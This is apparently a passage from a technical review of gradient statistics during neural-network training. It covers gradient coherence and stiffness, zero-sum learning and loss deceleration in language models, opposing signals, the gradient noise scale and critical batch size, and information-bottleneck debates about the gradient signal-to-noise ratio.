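Using mini-batches instead of single examples saves computation but changes the measured agreement between gradients. If the coherence of single examples is 0.01, the coherence of random batches of 128 is 0.56, because averaging removes most of what the examples don't share. Sankararaman and colleagues measured cosines between batches of this size, so their values are not comparable with Fort and colleagues' values for single images.

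### Do shared directions generalize?

Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed that agreement between examples' gradients explains why networks generalize even though they can memorize random data. Gradients that point the same way add up, so training moves the parameters furthest in directions that help many examples. Removing one example barely changes these directions, though it would eliminate a direction that only that example supports. Improvements along the shared directions should therefore carry over to unseen examples.

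Chatterjee and Zielinski illustrate this with a linear model and four training examples. Each example has a private feature, and all four share another. The mean gradient is four times as large along the shared feature as along any private one, and mα is 2.5. Without the shared feature, mα is 1, and the model can only memorize.

They then trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on a copy with random noise in place of the images. The network fitted both training sets. Measured on 50,000 examples, mα peaked at about 40 on the real images and usually stayed below 5 on the noise.

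Chatterjee and Zielinski found stronger evidence by intervening in training. For each parameter, they replaced the average of the gradients from three small batches with the median, which suppresses directions that only a few examples share. When half the images were noise, ordinary training fitted all of them, leaving a gap of 77 percentage points between training and test accuracy. Training with the median fitted only the real images, and the gap was 26 points. When all the images were noise, the network trained with the median learned nothing.

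The theoretical support is much weaker. Their upper bound on the gap between training and test loss contains the factor √(2(1 − α)). At the ResNet-50 peak, α is 40/50,000, or 0.0008, which makes this factor 0.04% smaller than it would be with no coherence. They describe the bound as extremely loose and useful only qualitatively.

Coherence can also rise while a network memorizes. After a brief initial surge, it typically rose to a peak and fell again on both real and random data, so Chatterjee and Zielinski attribute this pattern to optimization rather than generalization. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, mα reached 40 on pure noise, as high as in ResNet-50 on real images. The memorization was visible only in the first few layers, where mα was close to 1, much lower than on real images. Someone monitoring an unfamiliar network would not know in advance which layers to check. *Memorization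 in image classification* (2026) also reports that memorized examples help one another even when the images are random pixels.

A fall in coherence (α) is just as ambiguous. Examples the network has already fitted have gradients near zero, so coherence shrinks in proportion to the fraction still unfitted. If the network fits 90% of the examples, α drops tenfold even if the gradients of the remaining 10% agree as much as before.

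A few examples can also dominate the measure. With wrong labels on 10% of CIFAR-10, *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) found that the mislabelled examples contributed almost as much gradient norm as all the others combined. If that total is a sum of individual norms, each mislabelled gradient is about nine times as long as a clean one, and the mislabelled examples account for about 90% of the denominator of α. Cosine stiffness avoids this problem because it does not depend on gradient length.

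### From memorization to generalization

Fort and colleagues measured stiffness throughout training in small image classifiers. At first, a gradient step on one image helped only images of the same class. Stiffness between images of different classes then increased. Once the networks began to overfit, stiffness fell towards zero, even between images of the same class. It also fell between pairs of training images, so detecting the drop might not require held-out data.

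Overfitting is roughly the reverse of grokking, which raises the question of whether stiffness recovers when a network groks. A test of this would have to use matching learning rates, because Fort and colleagues found that, at the same training loss, a higher learning rate meant two images had to be closer together for a gradient step on one to reduce the loss on the other.

Grokking conflicts with one prediction of the coherence theory. Chatterjee and Zielinski expect that with a small enough learning rate, the gap between training and test performance can't shrink as training continues, and they say a violation would point to a limitation of the theory. The gap shrinks dramatically when a network groks. However, the prediction doesn't follow from their upper bound on the gap, because the gap can shrink even while the bound grows with every step.

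Weight decay might reconcile the theory with many cases of grokking. Chatterjee and Zielinski describe it as a background force that only well-supported directions can overcome. Nanda and colleagues argue that the penalty for memorizing grows with the number of training examples, while the penalty for the general solution stays constant. Together, these ideas suggest that weight decay would shrink weights that each serve a single example while preserving a circuit that serves all of them. This can't explain the division run of Power and colleagues, which grokked without weight decay.

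If this account is right, stiffness between training and test examples should increase as the general circuit grows, before test accuracy jumps. The closest published work doesn't measure stiffness. *NeuralGrok* (2025) tracked an entropy of the gradient's entries and found that it changed along with memorization and generalization on modular arithmetic, but this doesn't show whether different examples' gradients agree. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) treats grokking tasks as ones where the loss on each example can change independently, which would mean stiffness near zero, but its experiments compare how fast different training methods produce grokking.

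The symmetric addition split of Tian and colleagues, on which networks memorize without generalizing, could serve as the control for a measurement of stiffness.

### Loss deceleration in language models

Conflict between examples is more clearly linked to the speed of training. Sankararaman and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently small learning rates, stochastic gradient descent makes fast initial progress and then stalls at a level that depends on gradient confusion. In their experiments, which mostly compare architectures, confusion increased with depth and decreased with width.

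Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, studied such a slowdown during training. They trained six language models with 14 million to 472 million parameters for 262,144 steps, on batches of half a million tokens. On a plot with logarithmic axes for both loss and steps, each loss curve consists of two nearly straight lines that meet at a bend. They call the bend loss deceleration. After it, the loss at step T is approximately

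L_d × (t_d/T)^(r_d),

where t_d is the step at the bend, L_d is the loss there and r_d is the slope of the second line, with its sign reversed.

| Model | Step at the bend | Loss at the bend | Slope before | Slope after | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,900 | 4.05 | 0.17 | 0.013 | 3.88 |
| 144 million | 6,000 | 3.25 | 0.21 | 0.023 | 2.99 |
| 472 million | 4,600 | 3.16 | 0.23 | 0.035 | 2.80 |

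Doubling the number of steps lowers the smallest model's loss by 11% before the bend and by 0.9% after it, and the largest model's loss by 15% and 2.4%. The learning rate was constant after a warmup of 2,000 steps, so a schedule can't explain the bend, which also appeared in runs with a decaying learning rate. If the sequences were 1,024 tokens long, the formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction heads form at about 780 steps, well before the slowdown.

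To find out why progress slows, Mircea and colleagues measured the change Δℓᵢ in the loss on each token between step t and step 2t. Destructive interference is the share of these changes that cancels out:

D = 1 − |Σ Δℓᵢ| / Σ |Δℓᵢ|.

If M is the average size of the changes, the overall change in loss is exactly

|ΔL| = M(1 − D).

For example, if one token's loss falls by 0.6 and another's rises by 0.4, M is 0.5, D is 0.8 and the average loss falls by 0.1.

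During deceleration, D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which cut 1 − D from 0.5 to 0.05 and slowed progress tenfold. M fell from 0.75 to 0.5, meaning the losses on individual tokens were still changing by two-thirds as much as before, and this slowed progress another 1.5-fold. Progress slowed 15-fold in total, mostly because the changes on different tokens cancelled out. Mircea and colleagues call this zero-sum learning, because improving the loss on some tokens makes it worse on others.

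The pattern held across optimizers. In a GPT-2-style model, the bend came at step 5,650 with AdamW, a version of Adam, and at step 1,569 with Muon. D also rose earlier with Muon. With AdEMAMix, the bend came at about the same step as with AdamW, but afterwards D was typically lower and the loss fell faster.

### Do the gradients really oppose one another?

D shows how the slowdown divides between smaller changes and more cancellation. It isn't independent evidence that the slowdown happened, because D and the loss curve are computed from the same token losses. A high D can also occur without systematic conflict. If the changes in token loss were normally distributed with a mean improvement of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.63, M would be about 0.5 and D about 0.95. Anything that reduced the mean improvement without reducing the spread would raise D.

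Mircea and colleagues therefore also measured cancellation among the gradients, one parameter at a time, with the same formula. It was high from the start and peaked at about the time of the bend. A value near 1 may again mean that the gradients are unrelated rather than opposed, since the formula gives about 0.999 for half a million independent random numbers with a mean of zero. Stiffness would distinguish the two cases, because the cosines between unrelated gradients average near zero, while those between opposed groups are clearly negative.

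The gradient measurement also relies on a proxy. Computing true per-token gradients requires one backward pass per token, which takes about 1,000 times as much computation. The proxy uses a single backward pass and splits each layer's gradient by token position. Because attention connects positions, the part assigned to one token can include effects on the losses of later tokens. Mircea and colleagues checked the proxy against true gradients in models of up to 144 million parameters. Both measures approached complete cancellation during deceleration, but the proxy consistently underestimated the amount of cancellation.

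They also tested whether the gradients account for the changes in token loss. After the bend, the actual changes over a single step correlated almost perfectly with the predictions of a straight-line approximation. When they split the cancellation in those predictions into separate factors, they found that most of its increase came from the gradients cancelling each other rather than from the direction of the update.

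The timing of the rise in D depends on the interval between measurements. Longer intervals lower D, and in an early experiment it dropped abruptly whenever the spacing between checkpoints increased tenfold. Over single steps, D on held-out text approached its maximum well before the slowdown, while D on the batch used for the step rose until the slowdown and then fell. The main checkpoints were at powers of two, and the slowdown came between steps 4,096 and 8,192, so these data can't show exactly how far the rise in D preceded it. There was also no matched run without a slowdown.

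Rising curvature is another possible cause, since it could make updates overshoot for some tokens but not others. To test this, Mircea and colleagues fitted a parabola to the loss along each update. The curvature along the update peaked and began to fall before deceleration, and the landscape was much flatter afterwards. This is evidence against rising curvature as the cause, but it doesn't rule out high curvature in other directions, because this measure, like critical sharpness, depends on the update's direction.

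### Opposing signals

There is good evidence that gradient conflict and sharpness rise together in image classifiers. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and recorded the loss on every image. At a given step, they picked the images whose loss had just risen or fallen most, then sorted them by eye into groups of 20.

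The groups came in pairs that shared a conspicuous feature but had different labels. Most images with blue sky show a plane, for example, but some show other things. A training step that strengthens the link between sky and "plane" lowers the loss on the planes and raises it on the others, and the next step does the opposite. In text, one such pair is sequences where "the" follows a colon and sequences where a new line does. The image groups had much larger gradients than random training images and much more curvature along the top Hessian eigenvector.

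A few examples can dominate the curvature even when their gradients cancel, as in a model with one weight w. Suppose a feature has strength s in an image, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−sw)) for planes and log(1 + e^(sw)) for other images. At w = 0, the gradients are −s/2 and s/2, so they cancel if equal numbers of planes and other images have the same s. The curvatures are both s²/4, so they add up. If 1% of the images have s = 10 and the rest have s = 0.1, with equal numbers of planes and other images in each group, that 1% contributes 99% of the curvature and no net gradient.

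If w then swings to 0.5, the loss on the sky images that are not planes jumps from 0.7 to 5, but the average loss over the whole dataset rises by only about 0.02. The oscillation can therefore grow for some time before the training loss spikes. Rosenfeld and Risteski argue that training amplifies such features because they are useful before the network learns better ones. In the model above, doubling s quadruples the curvature, so this amplification is one possible explanation for progressive sharpening.

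Agreement within each group matters as much as conflict between groups. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) tested this with a group of outlying examples that had an advantage in training at the edge of stability. Randomizing the examples' directions while holding their distance from the rest of the data fixed removed the advantage. Large individual gradients are not enough to dominate the top eigenvector if they point in unrelated directions.

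Opposing signals repeatedly produce strong conflict during ordinary training, so a burst of conflict is not evidence of a transition. Mircea and colleagues found a different pattern, zero-sum learning, in which cancellation spread across the data while curvature along the update fell. Recording the losses of the same examples over several consecutive steps would help distinguish the two. With opposing signals, the same groups of examples alternately improve and worsen, and much of the change cancels over two steps, whereas in zero-sum learning, cancellation between tokens remains high over thousands of steps.

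## Does the gradient noise scale jump at transitions or drift with the loss?

The gradient noise scale is the total variance of the per-example gradients divided by the squared norm of their mean. Estimating it takes almost no extra computation when a model trains on several GPUs. In most measured runs, it drifts upwards as the loss falls. No published study appears to have tracked it through grokking or the formation of induction heads, so whether it jumps during either is unknown.

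### Deriving the noise scale

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived the noise scale by working out how much a single update can lower the loss. Let g be the true gradient, H the Hessian and Σ the covariance matrix of the per-example gradients. A batch of B random examples gives an estimate of g with covariance Σ/B. After a step along that estimate with learning rate η, the expected loss on a quadratic is

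L − η‖g‖² + ½η²(gᵀHg + tr(HΣ)/B).

The last term is the loss added by noise, which is largest when the noise lies along steep directions. With the best η for each batch size, the expected improvement is

ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ) / (gᵀHg)

and ΔL_max is the improvement from a step along the exact gradient. If the noise scale B_noise is 256, a batch of 64 achieves 20% of the maximum improvement, a batch of 256 achieves 50% and a batch of 1,024 achieves 80%. The noise scale therefore predicts the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches save few steps and mostly use up more data.

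Computing this full form requires products with the Hessian. If the curvature were the same in every direction, it would cancel and leave the simple form, tr(Σ)/‖g‖², which most studies measure. For a batch of size B, one version of the gradient signal-to-noise ratio is √(B‖g‖²/tr(Σ)), the square root of the ratio of B to the simple form.

The two forms can differ because real curvature varies widely across directions. Suppose two directions have curvatures of 100 and 1, and the noise variance is 1 in each. The simple form is about 2 whether the mean gradient is (0.1, 1) or (1, 0.1), but the full form is about 50 in the first case and about 1 in the second. McCandlish and colleagues found that the two forms usually differed only by a small constant factor.

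### Estimating it from two batch sizes

The expected squared norm of a batch gradient is ‖g‖² + tr(Σ)/B, so measurements at two batch sizes give two equations for two unknowns. For example, suppose the average squared norm is 5 for batches of 64 and 1.5 for batches of 512. Then

‖g‖² = (512 × 1.5 − 64 × 5) / (512 − 64) = 1

tr(Σ) = (5 − 1.5) / (1/64 − 1/512) = 256,

and the noise scale is 256. When several GPUs share a batch, each one computes a gradient on its own part before they average the results. The norms before and after averaging provide the two measurements.

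When the noise scale is much larger than the batch sizes, small errors in the measured squared norms can change the estimate a lot. If the noise scale were 25,600 in this example, the expected squared norms would be 401 and 51, and overestimating the 51 by 1% would reduce the estimated noise scale to about 16,100. McCandlish and colleagues therefore keep separate running averages of ‖g‖² and tr(Σ), and only then divide one average by the other.

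Smoothing can hide a jump in the gradient noise scale. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used running averages that keep 95% of their previous value at each measurement for language models and 99.5% for image models. After a sudden change, these averages take about 45 measurements for language models and 460 for image models to reflect 90% of it.

In *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale*, Gray, Tiwari and colleagues (2024) found in simulations that, for a given number of examples, the noise scale estimate is most precise when the smaller batch is a single example. Computing a separate gradient norm for every example usually slows training, so they used only the normalization layers, which rescale the network's internal activations and have few parameters. Their GPU code computes the per-example norms for these layers during the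 ordinary backward pass, with no loss of speed.

In a 111-million-parameter language model, the noise scale of the whole model was about 1.4 times that of its normalization layers. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the noise scale of the normalization layers also predicted that of the whole model, after the team corrected for a bug that had shrunk the estimates by a constant factor. But this relationship was fitted over a whole run, so the noise scale of these layers might not reflect a brief change in a few attention heads.

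### Growth as the loss falls

McCandlish and colleagues expected the noise scale to grow during training for two reasons. The mean gradient shrinks as the network approaches a minimum, and fewer examples may share the patterns still to be learned. The noise scale grew in most of their tasks, but not in two models that learned to reproduce images. The table shows some of their measurements of the simple form of the noise scale.

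| Task | Unit | Early in training | Average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST classifier | Images | 50 | 900 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | Images | 400 | 2,000 |
| ImageNet classifier | Images | 4,000 | 30,000 |
| Billion Word language model | Tokens | 1,000 | 150,000 |
| SVHN autoencoder | Images | 2 | 2 |

Language models of different sizes had about the same noise scale at the same loss. Larger models reached higher noise scales only because they reached lower losses.

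*OpenGNS*, a public dataset of 433 training runs, extends this result to newer architectures. It covers image classifiers, GPT-style language models and image-generating diffusion transformers, with between 11 million and 1 billion parameters. Aach and colleagues scaled the models up with muP, a method that lets settings tuned on a small model carry over to a wider one. Within each of the three model types, models of different sizes again had similar noise scales at the same training loss, as long as the learning rate suited the batch size.

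### Shrinking gradients and the temperature of training

The noise scale can rise because the mean gradient shrinks, even if gradients vary no more across examples than before. Suppose half the examples have the loss 10(w − 0.1)² and half have 10(w + 0.1)², the two losses that illustrated the commutator defect. The mean gradient is 20w, and each example's gradient differs from it by 2, so the noise scale is 4/(20w)², or 0.01/w². As w falls from 1 to 0.01, the noise scale rises from 0.01 to 100, while the variance stays at 4. *OpenGNS* records the variance and the squared mean gradient separately, which makes it possible to check whether a rise in the noise scale comes from a smaller mean gradient.

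With mini-batches, w never settles at zero because each random batch pushes it away again. Once these pushes balance the pull towards the minimum, dividing the variance by the average squared gradient gives a noise scale of

B(2/(ηλ) − 1),

where λ is the curvature, 20 here. For single examples, this is 9 at η = 0.01 and 99 at η = 0.001. A lower learning rate keeps w closer to the minimum, where the mean gradient is smaller. The noise scale also falls towards zero as λ approaches the stability limit of 2/η, so in this model progressive sharpening alone would lower it.

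McCandlish and colleagues call the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, the temperature of training. They temporarily reduced it 16-fold in an image classifier and a language model by changing the learning rate, the batch size or both. In every case, the noise scale rose about 16-fold and returned roughly to its earlier value when they restored the settings. Gray and colleagues repeated the experiment on their 111-million-parameter model. Changing the learning rate had the predicted effect on the noise scale, but changing the batch size did not.

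Training schedules can therefore make the noise scale jump without any transition. On ImageNet, McCandlish and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold at three points. The noise scale was between 2,000 and 100,000 in the main phase of training, and reached hundreds of thousands and even millions after the later cuts. Developers of large language models also raise the batch size during training. According to *LIBRA* (2026), Llama 3 went from 4 million tokens per batch to 8 million and then 16 million.

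### What a jump would add to the loss curve

If the noise scale depended only on the loss and the temperature, then at a constant temperature it would contain the same information as the loss curve. *Time Transfer* (2024) describes earlier work that models the dependence on the loss as a power law. If the noise scale were proportional to 1/L⁵, for example, a sudden 10% drop in the loss L would raise it by 69%. A jump of that size when induction heads form would then add no information beyond the drop in the loss.

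A more informative test would compare the noise scale with the value expected at the same loss and temperature. An excess during a transition would mean that the examples' gradients had changed in a way that the average loss does not show. The agreement between model sizes in *OpenGNS* doesn't rule out such an excess, because if every model went through the same transition at about the same loss, their curves could share a jump and still overlap.

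Grokking could provide a clearer test, because test accuracy changes long after training accuracy has levelled off. The training loss may still be falling slowly, so the comparison would have to account for that. Near-zero gradients would also make the noise scale very sensitive to small errors in ‖g‖².

### Measuring the critical batch size directly

OpenAI used the noise scale to guide its choice of batch size for GPT-3. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) question this use in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* because the simple form of the noise scale assumes plain stochastic gradient descent and equal curvature in all directions. Language models usually train with Adam and have very unequal curvature.

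"Critical Batch Size Revisited" measured the critical batch size directly on OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. It started several branches from a saved checkpoint, each with the batch size multiplied by a different k and the learning rate by √k. It took the critical batch size to be the largest batch whose smoothed loss after 2 billion tokens was no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller batch.

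In both models, the critical batch size was near zero at the start, grew quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The smaller model reached half that level by 168 billion tokens. To test whether the result was useful, the team trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a batch size that doubled twice as the critical batch size grew. It reached a slightly lower loss than a run with a small, constant batch size, in 43% fewer steps.

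At checkpoints of the same models, the noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower than the critical batch size. The two followed fairly similar trends in the smaller model but clearly different ones in the larger model. A constant-factor error would not interfere with detecting transitions, but a different trend could, because it means the noise scale can change when the useful batch size does not.

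Part of the gap may come from the definition of the critical batch size. McCandlish and colleagues define it by how much extra data a larger batch needs to reach the same loss. Aach and colleagues argue that the branching test measures something closer to the largest batch that training can tolerate. When they allowed 20% extra data, they found a much smaller gap. The noise scale was still too low for language and diffusion models, and too high for image classifiers. Allowing 10%, 30% or 50% did not change the direction of these errors, although the gap for classifiers nearly closed at 50%.

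Unequal curvature is a plausible cause of the remaining errors. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026), increasing the batch size 16-fold partway through language-model training led to a higher loss than training with the smaller batch. Keeping small-batch updates in only the sharpest 0.001% of directions removed up to 59.5% of this gap over the next 8% of training, while keeping them in the same number of random directions barely helped. The simple form gives the sharpest directions no extra weight, although they account for much of the effect of batch size.

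### Evidence at known transitions

The OLMo measurements are too far apart to reveal a jump. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that the induction circuit in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model reached its final size after 20 to 23 billion tokens. Merrill and colleagues measured the noise scale of their smaller model at the start of training and after 10,000 steps, or about 21 billion tokens at the default batch size. Almost all of the circuit's development would fall between those two measurements.

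A later transition in the same OLMo model is also hard to test with these data. The model's attention heads began to direct much of their attention to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. This change was half complete at 264 billion tokens, but the nearest noise-scale measurements were at about 210 billion and 420 billion tokens.

*OpenGNS* includes 178 language-model runs and has much more frequent measurements, but it does not record when induction heads formed. If its sequences are 1,024 tokens long, the formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts that the heads form after about 780 updates at a batch size of half a million tokens. The learning rate in those runs rises for the first 1,900 updates, so any effect of the heads would coincide with a change in temperature. Comparing runs with different batch sizes would not be enough to separate the two effects, because batch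 size also changes when induction heads form. According to earlier work that Aoyama and colleagues cite, it also changes when the attention heads that link grammatically related words form.

The closest work on grokking concerns gradient variance rather than the noise scale. Acharya and Dhakal (2026) studied modular arithmetic with AdamW and concluded that the generalizing solution lies in a sharp region that the optimizer can't enter while gradient variance is low. In their account, the long delay before generalization is the time it takes for enough variance to build up. This is plausible because noisier gradients increase Adam's second moment, which lets the optimizer enter sharper regions.

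Even if that account is correct, the noise scale need not jump. If the variance doubled while the squared mean gradient tripled, the noise scale would fall by a third.

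## Does a fall in gradient signal-to-noise separate fitting from compression?

The gradient signal-to-noise ratio is the size of the mean gradient divided by the gradient's standard deviation across batches or examples. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, argued that a sharp fall in this ratio separates a phase in which the network fits its labels from a later compression phase, in which its hidden layers lose information about the input. Other researchers have since found the same fall in several kinds of network, including some that do not compress.

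### Drift, diffusion and mutual information

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained a small network to give a yes-or-no answer for each of 4,096 possible inputs. Its layers narrowed from 12 units to 2, and its hidden units used tanh, which maps any number to the range from −1 to 1. For each layer, they computed the mean and standard deviation of the gradient across mini-batches. Until about epoch 350, in what they call the drift phase, the mean was much larger than the standard deviation, so successive updates pushed the weights in a consistent direction. In the diffusion phase that followed, the standard deviation was much larger than the mean, and the weights moved almost at random.

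They also tracked the mutual information between the input X and the output T of each layer:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T).

H(X) is the entropy of the input, its uncertainty in bits, and H(X|T) is the uncertainty that remains once T is known. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, H(X) is 12 bits. If a layer gives every input a different output, I(X;T) is also 12 bits. If it merges the inputs into 16 groups of 256, knowing the group leaves 8 bits of uncertainty, so I(X;T) is 4 bits. To calculate I(X;T), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted each unit's output into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1.

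During the first few hundred epochs, the layers gained information about the label. They then lost information about the input for thousands of epochs, starting at about the time the gradient ratio fell. The proposed explanation is that gradient noise causes the loss:

1. Once the training error is small, random fluctuations dominate the updates.
2. The weights spread out until their distribution is as broad as the training error allows.
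3. Weights drawn from this distribution make H(X|T) as large as possible, which makes I(X;T) as small as possible.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed this process largely explains why deep networks avoid overfitting. But when they trained on only 5% of the inputs, compression also removed information about the labels.

### Why the ratio falls

The ratio can fall without any noise in the updates or any hidden layer to compress. The one-parameter model from the previous section has the losses 10(w − 0.1)² and 10(w + 0.1)². Its mean gradient shrinks near the minimum while the spread across examples stays the same, and the ratio is 10|w|. Starting from w = 0.5, full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.005 shrinks w by 10% per step, so the ratio after t steps is 5 × 0.9^t.

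The ratio drops below 1 at step 16, or at step 32 with half the learning rate. By the definition above, the model has then entered the diffusion phase, although its path contains no randomness. The decline also looks more abrupt on a logarithmic time axis, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used. The ratio falls by a third between steps 1 and 5, but 68-fold between steps 10 and 50, which cover an equal distance on that axis.

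In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) give the same explanation for real networks. Weights start small and fitting most examples requires larger ones, so the gradients agree at first. Near the minimum, the mean gradient vanishes while the gradients for individual examples still point in different directions. They observed the signal-to-noise ratio fall in tanh networks, ReLU networks, a linear network with a single hidden unit, and larger networks trained on MNIST digits.

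How far the gradient signal-to-noise ratio falls depends on whether the network can fit every example. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, compared a small and a large convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using plain stochastic gradient descent at fixed learning rates. The small network could not fit all the data, and mini-batch noise kept it away from the minimum, so its ratio levelled off. The ratio settled at a higher value when the learning rate was higher.

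If a network can fit every example, the individual gradients vanish along with the full gradient, and the ratio should in theory approach a constant. In the large network, however, the ratio kept falling. The typical mini-batch gradient shrank roughly as the 0.78th power of the full gradient, so a 1,000-fold drop in the full gradient would accompany a 220-fold drop in mini-batch gradients and only about a fivefold drop in the ratio. With less training data, the exponent approached 1. In grokking, a network that memorizes its training set can fit every example, so its ratio may barely change between memorization and generalization.

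### Does the noise cause compression?

Saxe and colleagues tested whether gradient noise causes compression by training the tanh network with full batches, which removes the randomness from the updates. The network compressed about as much as it did with mini-batches. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the gradient signal-to-noise ratio still fell, but information about the input kept rising in every ReLU layer.

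They attribute the difference to the binning. A tanh unit with weight 0.2 maps inputs of 1, 2 and 3 to 0.20, 0.38 and 0.54, which fall into three separate bins. At weight 3, all three outputs exceed 0.99 and share the last bin. The larger weight has saturated the unit, so the measured information drops. A ReLU unit with weight 3 outputs 3, 6 and 9, which stay in separate bins unless the bins are very wide.

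Saxe and colleagues also object to the last step of the proposed mechanism. The distribution of weights describes how the weights vary between training runs, whereas H(X|T) describes uncertainty about the input to one trained network. Noise can make the final weights unpredictable without increasing uncertainty about the input to any particular network.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, question whether the tracked quantity is mutual information. An ordinary network is deterministic, and tanh gives different numbers different outputs. For almost any weights, each of the 4,096 inputs therefore produces a distinct pattern in every layer, and the true I(X;T) is always 12 bits. With continuous inputs, the true value is infinite. The binned value can change only because the bins are coarse. Computers also round numbers, but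 much more finely. When Saxe and colleagues used bins as fine as machine precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training.

The binned value is still a useful measure of clustering. It falls when a layer gives similar outputs to many inputs, and Goldfeld and colleagues found that each cluster consists mostly of inputs from the same class. To study information that can really change, they added a little random noise to each hidden unit's output. Compression then appeared in the tanh network as its clusters tightened.

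Constraining the weight matrices to limit saturation eliminated the clusters and the compression, while test accuracy rose from 97% to 98%. In the unconstrained network, test loss began to rise at about epoch 3,200, while two layers were still compressing. Compression therefore isn't necessary for good generalization and doesn't guarantee it.

Clustering can have causes other than saturation. The review *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) attributes the compression phase to activation functions that flatten at both ends, such as tanh. But Goldfeld and colleagues also observed compression in a purely linear network, where narrow layers projected different inputs onto nearby points.

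A network can also discard irrelevant information without a separate compression phase. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 100 input features, only 30 of which affected the answer. The network's information about the other 70 rose briefly, then fell while it was still fitting the task. Its total information about the input kept rising, so the usual measurement, which tracks only that total, would not have shown the fall.

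### The defence of compression

Shwartz-Ziv (2022), in the thesis *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, replies that the ReLU result depends on the choice of bins. Saxe and colleagues used one range for all layers and epochs, set by the largest activation anywhere in training, although activations vary greatly between layers and over time. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the measurement to the activations and found compression even without saturating units. The amount varied widely with the random initialization, and only last-layer compression correlated positively with generalization.

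Shwartz-Ziv also cites reports of compression in larger networks, including image classifiers trained on ImageNet. However, *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found no compression phase in standard convolutional networks, even with tanh. It is still unsettled how common compression is, partly because different estimators give different results.

Finding compression in more networks would not show that gradient noise causes it, because regularization may account for some of the compression. Chelombiev and colleagues found that L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, increased compression significantly. According to Shwartz-Ziv, another group saw compression in ReLU networks on MNIST only when they trained with weight decay.

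The most direct evidence for a link comes from varying the mini-batch size. For each size, Shwartz-Ziv recorded the iteration at which the signal-to-noise ratio changed fastest and the iteration at which compression began. The two iterations were roughly linearly related.

This would be expected if noise caused compression, but also if both onsets simply followed the pace of training. A batch size that makes the network learn faster would bring forward both the approach to a minimum, where the ratio falls, and the growth of the weights, which saturates the units. Saxe and colleagues' experiments separate these explanations better because each changes one factor and leaves the other in place. The ratio falls in ReLU networks even though they don't compress, and tanh networks still compress when full-batch training removes the noise from their updates.

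### Ratios for single parameters

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters*, use a different version of the ratio to study generalization. For each parameter j, they define rⱼ as the squared mean of its gradient divided by its variance across examples. They then derive how much of the improvement from one small training step carries over to new data:

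R = 1 − (1/n) Σⱼ Wⱼ / (rⱼ + 1/n),

where n is the number of training examples and Wⱼ is the share of the drop in training loss that comes from parameter j. If every parameter has the same ratio r, this simplifies to nr/(1 + nr). With 1,000 examples, a ratio of 0.01 means that 91% of the improvement carries over, while a ratio of 0.0001 means that only 9% does.

The formula closely matched measurements early in training on MNIST, across different network widths, dataset sizes and amounts of label noise. Later in training it matched less closely, although the correlation stayed high. The derivation assumes that training and test gradients follow the same distribution, which stops being true once a network has memorized its training examples. The formula is therefore unreliable during the long period between memorization and grokking.

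On CIFAR images, the average of rⱼ over all parameters rose early in training and stayed high. With random labels, it stayed low throughout. This average can rise while the ratio that falls from drift to diffusion is falling, because the two ratios weight parameters differently.

For example, suppose one parameter's gradient has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, and another's has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Later the means are 1 and 0.2, with the same standard deviations. The ratio for the whole layer falls from about 1 to 0.1 because the larger gradients dominate it. The average of rⱼ rises from 0.5 to 1.05 because the second parameter's small gradients now mostly have the same sign. A study of transitions should therefore state which ratio it uses.

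Later work has used such ratios to improve training rather than to detect transitions. *Domain Generalization Guided by Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio of Parameters* (2023) applies Liu and colleagues' measure to an image classifier that must handle unfamiliar kinds of images. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) compares gradient estimates based on individual turns with estimates based on whole sequences, for agents that act over many steps. The theory predicts that the fraction of steps that are real decisions determines how the signal-to-noise ratios of the two estimates compare. In the test environment, this fraction is 1/(1 + L), where L is the number of routine steps between decisions. The experiment measures the ratios at initialization, so it provides no evidence about how they change during training.

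### A sudden rise in physics-informed networks

The clearest recent report of an abrupt change in the ratio describes a rise. In *Learning in PINNs*, Anagnostopoulos, Toscano and colleagues (2024) studied physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation at many sample points. They trained tanh networks with full-batch Adam on four problems, including fluid flow in a mouse brain, and split the points into batches only to measure the gradients.

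The gradient signal-to-noise ratio fell early in training, as in the earlier studies. After fluctuating for a long time, it jumped to a higher, steadier level, which the team calls diffusion equilibrium. Test error fell fastest during the jump. At the same time, the weights grew rapidly and many tanh units saturated, so compression accompanied a rise in the ratio instead of following a fall.

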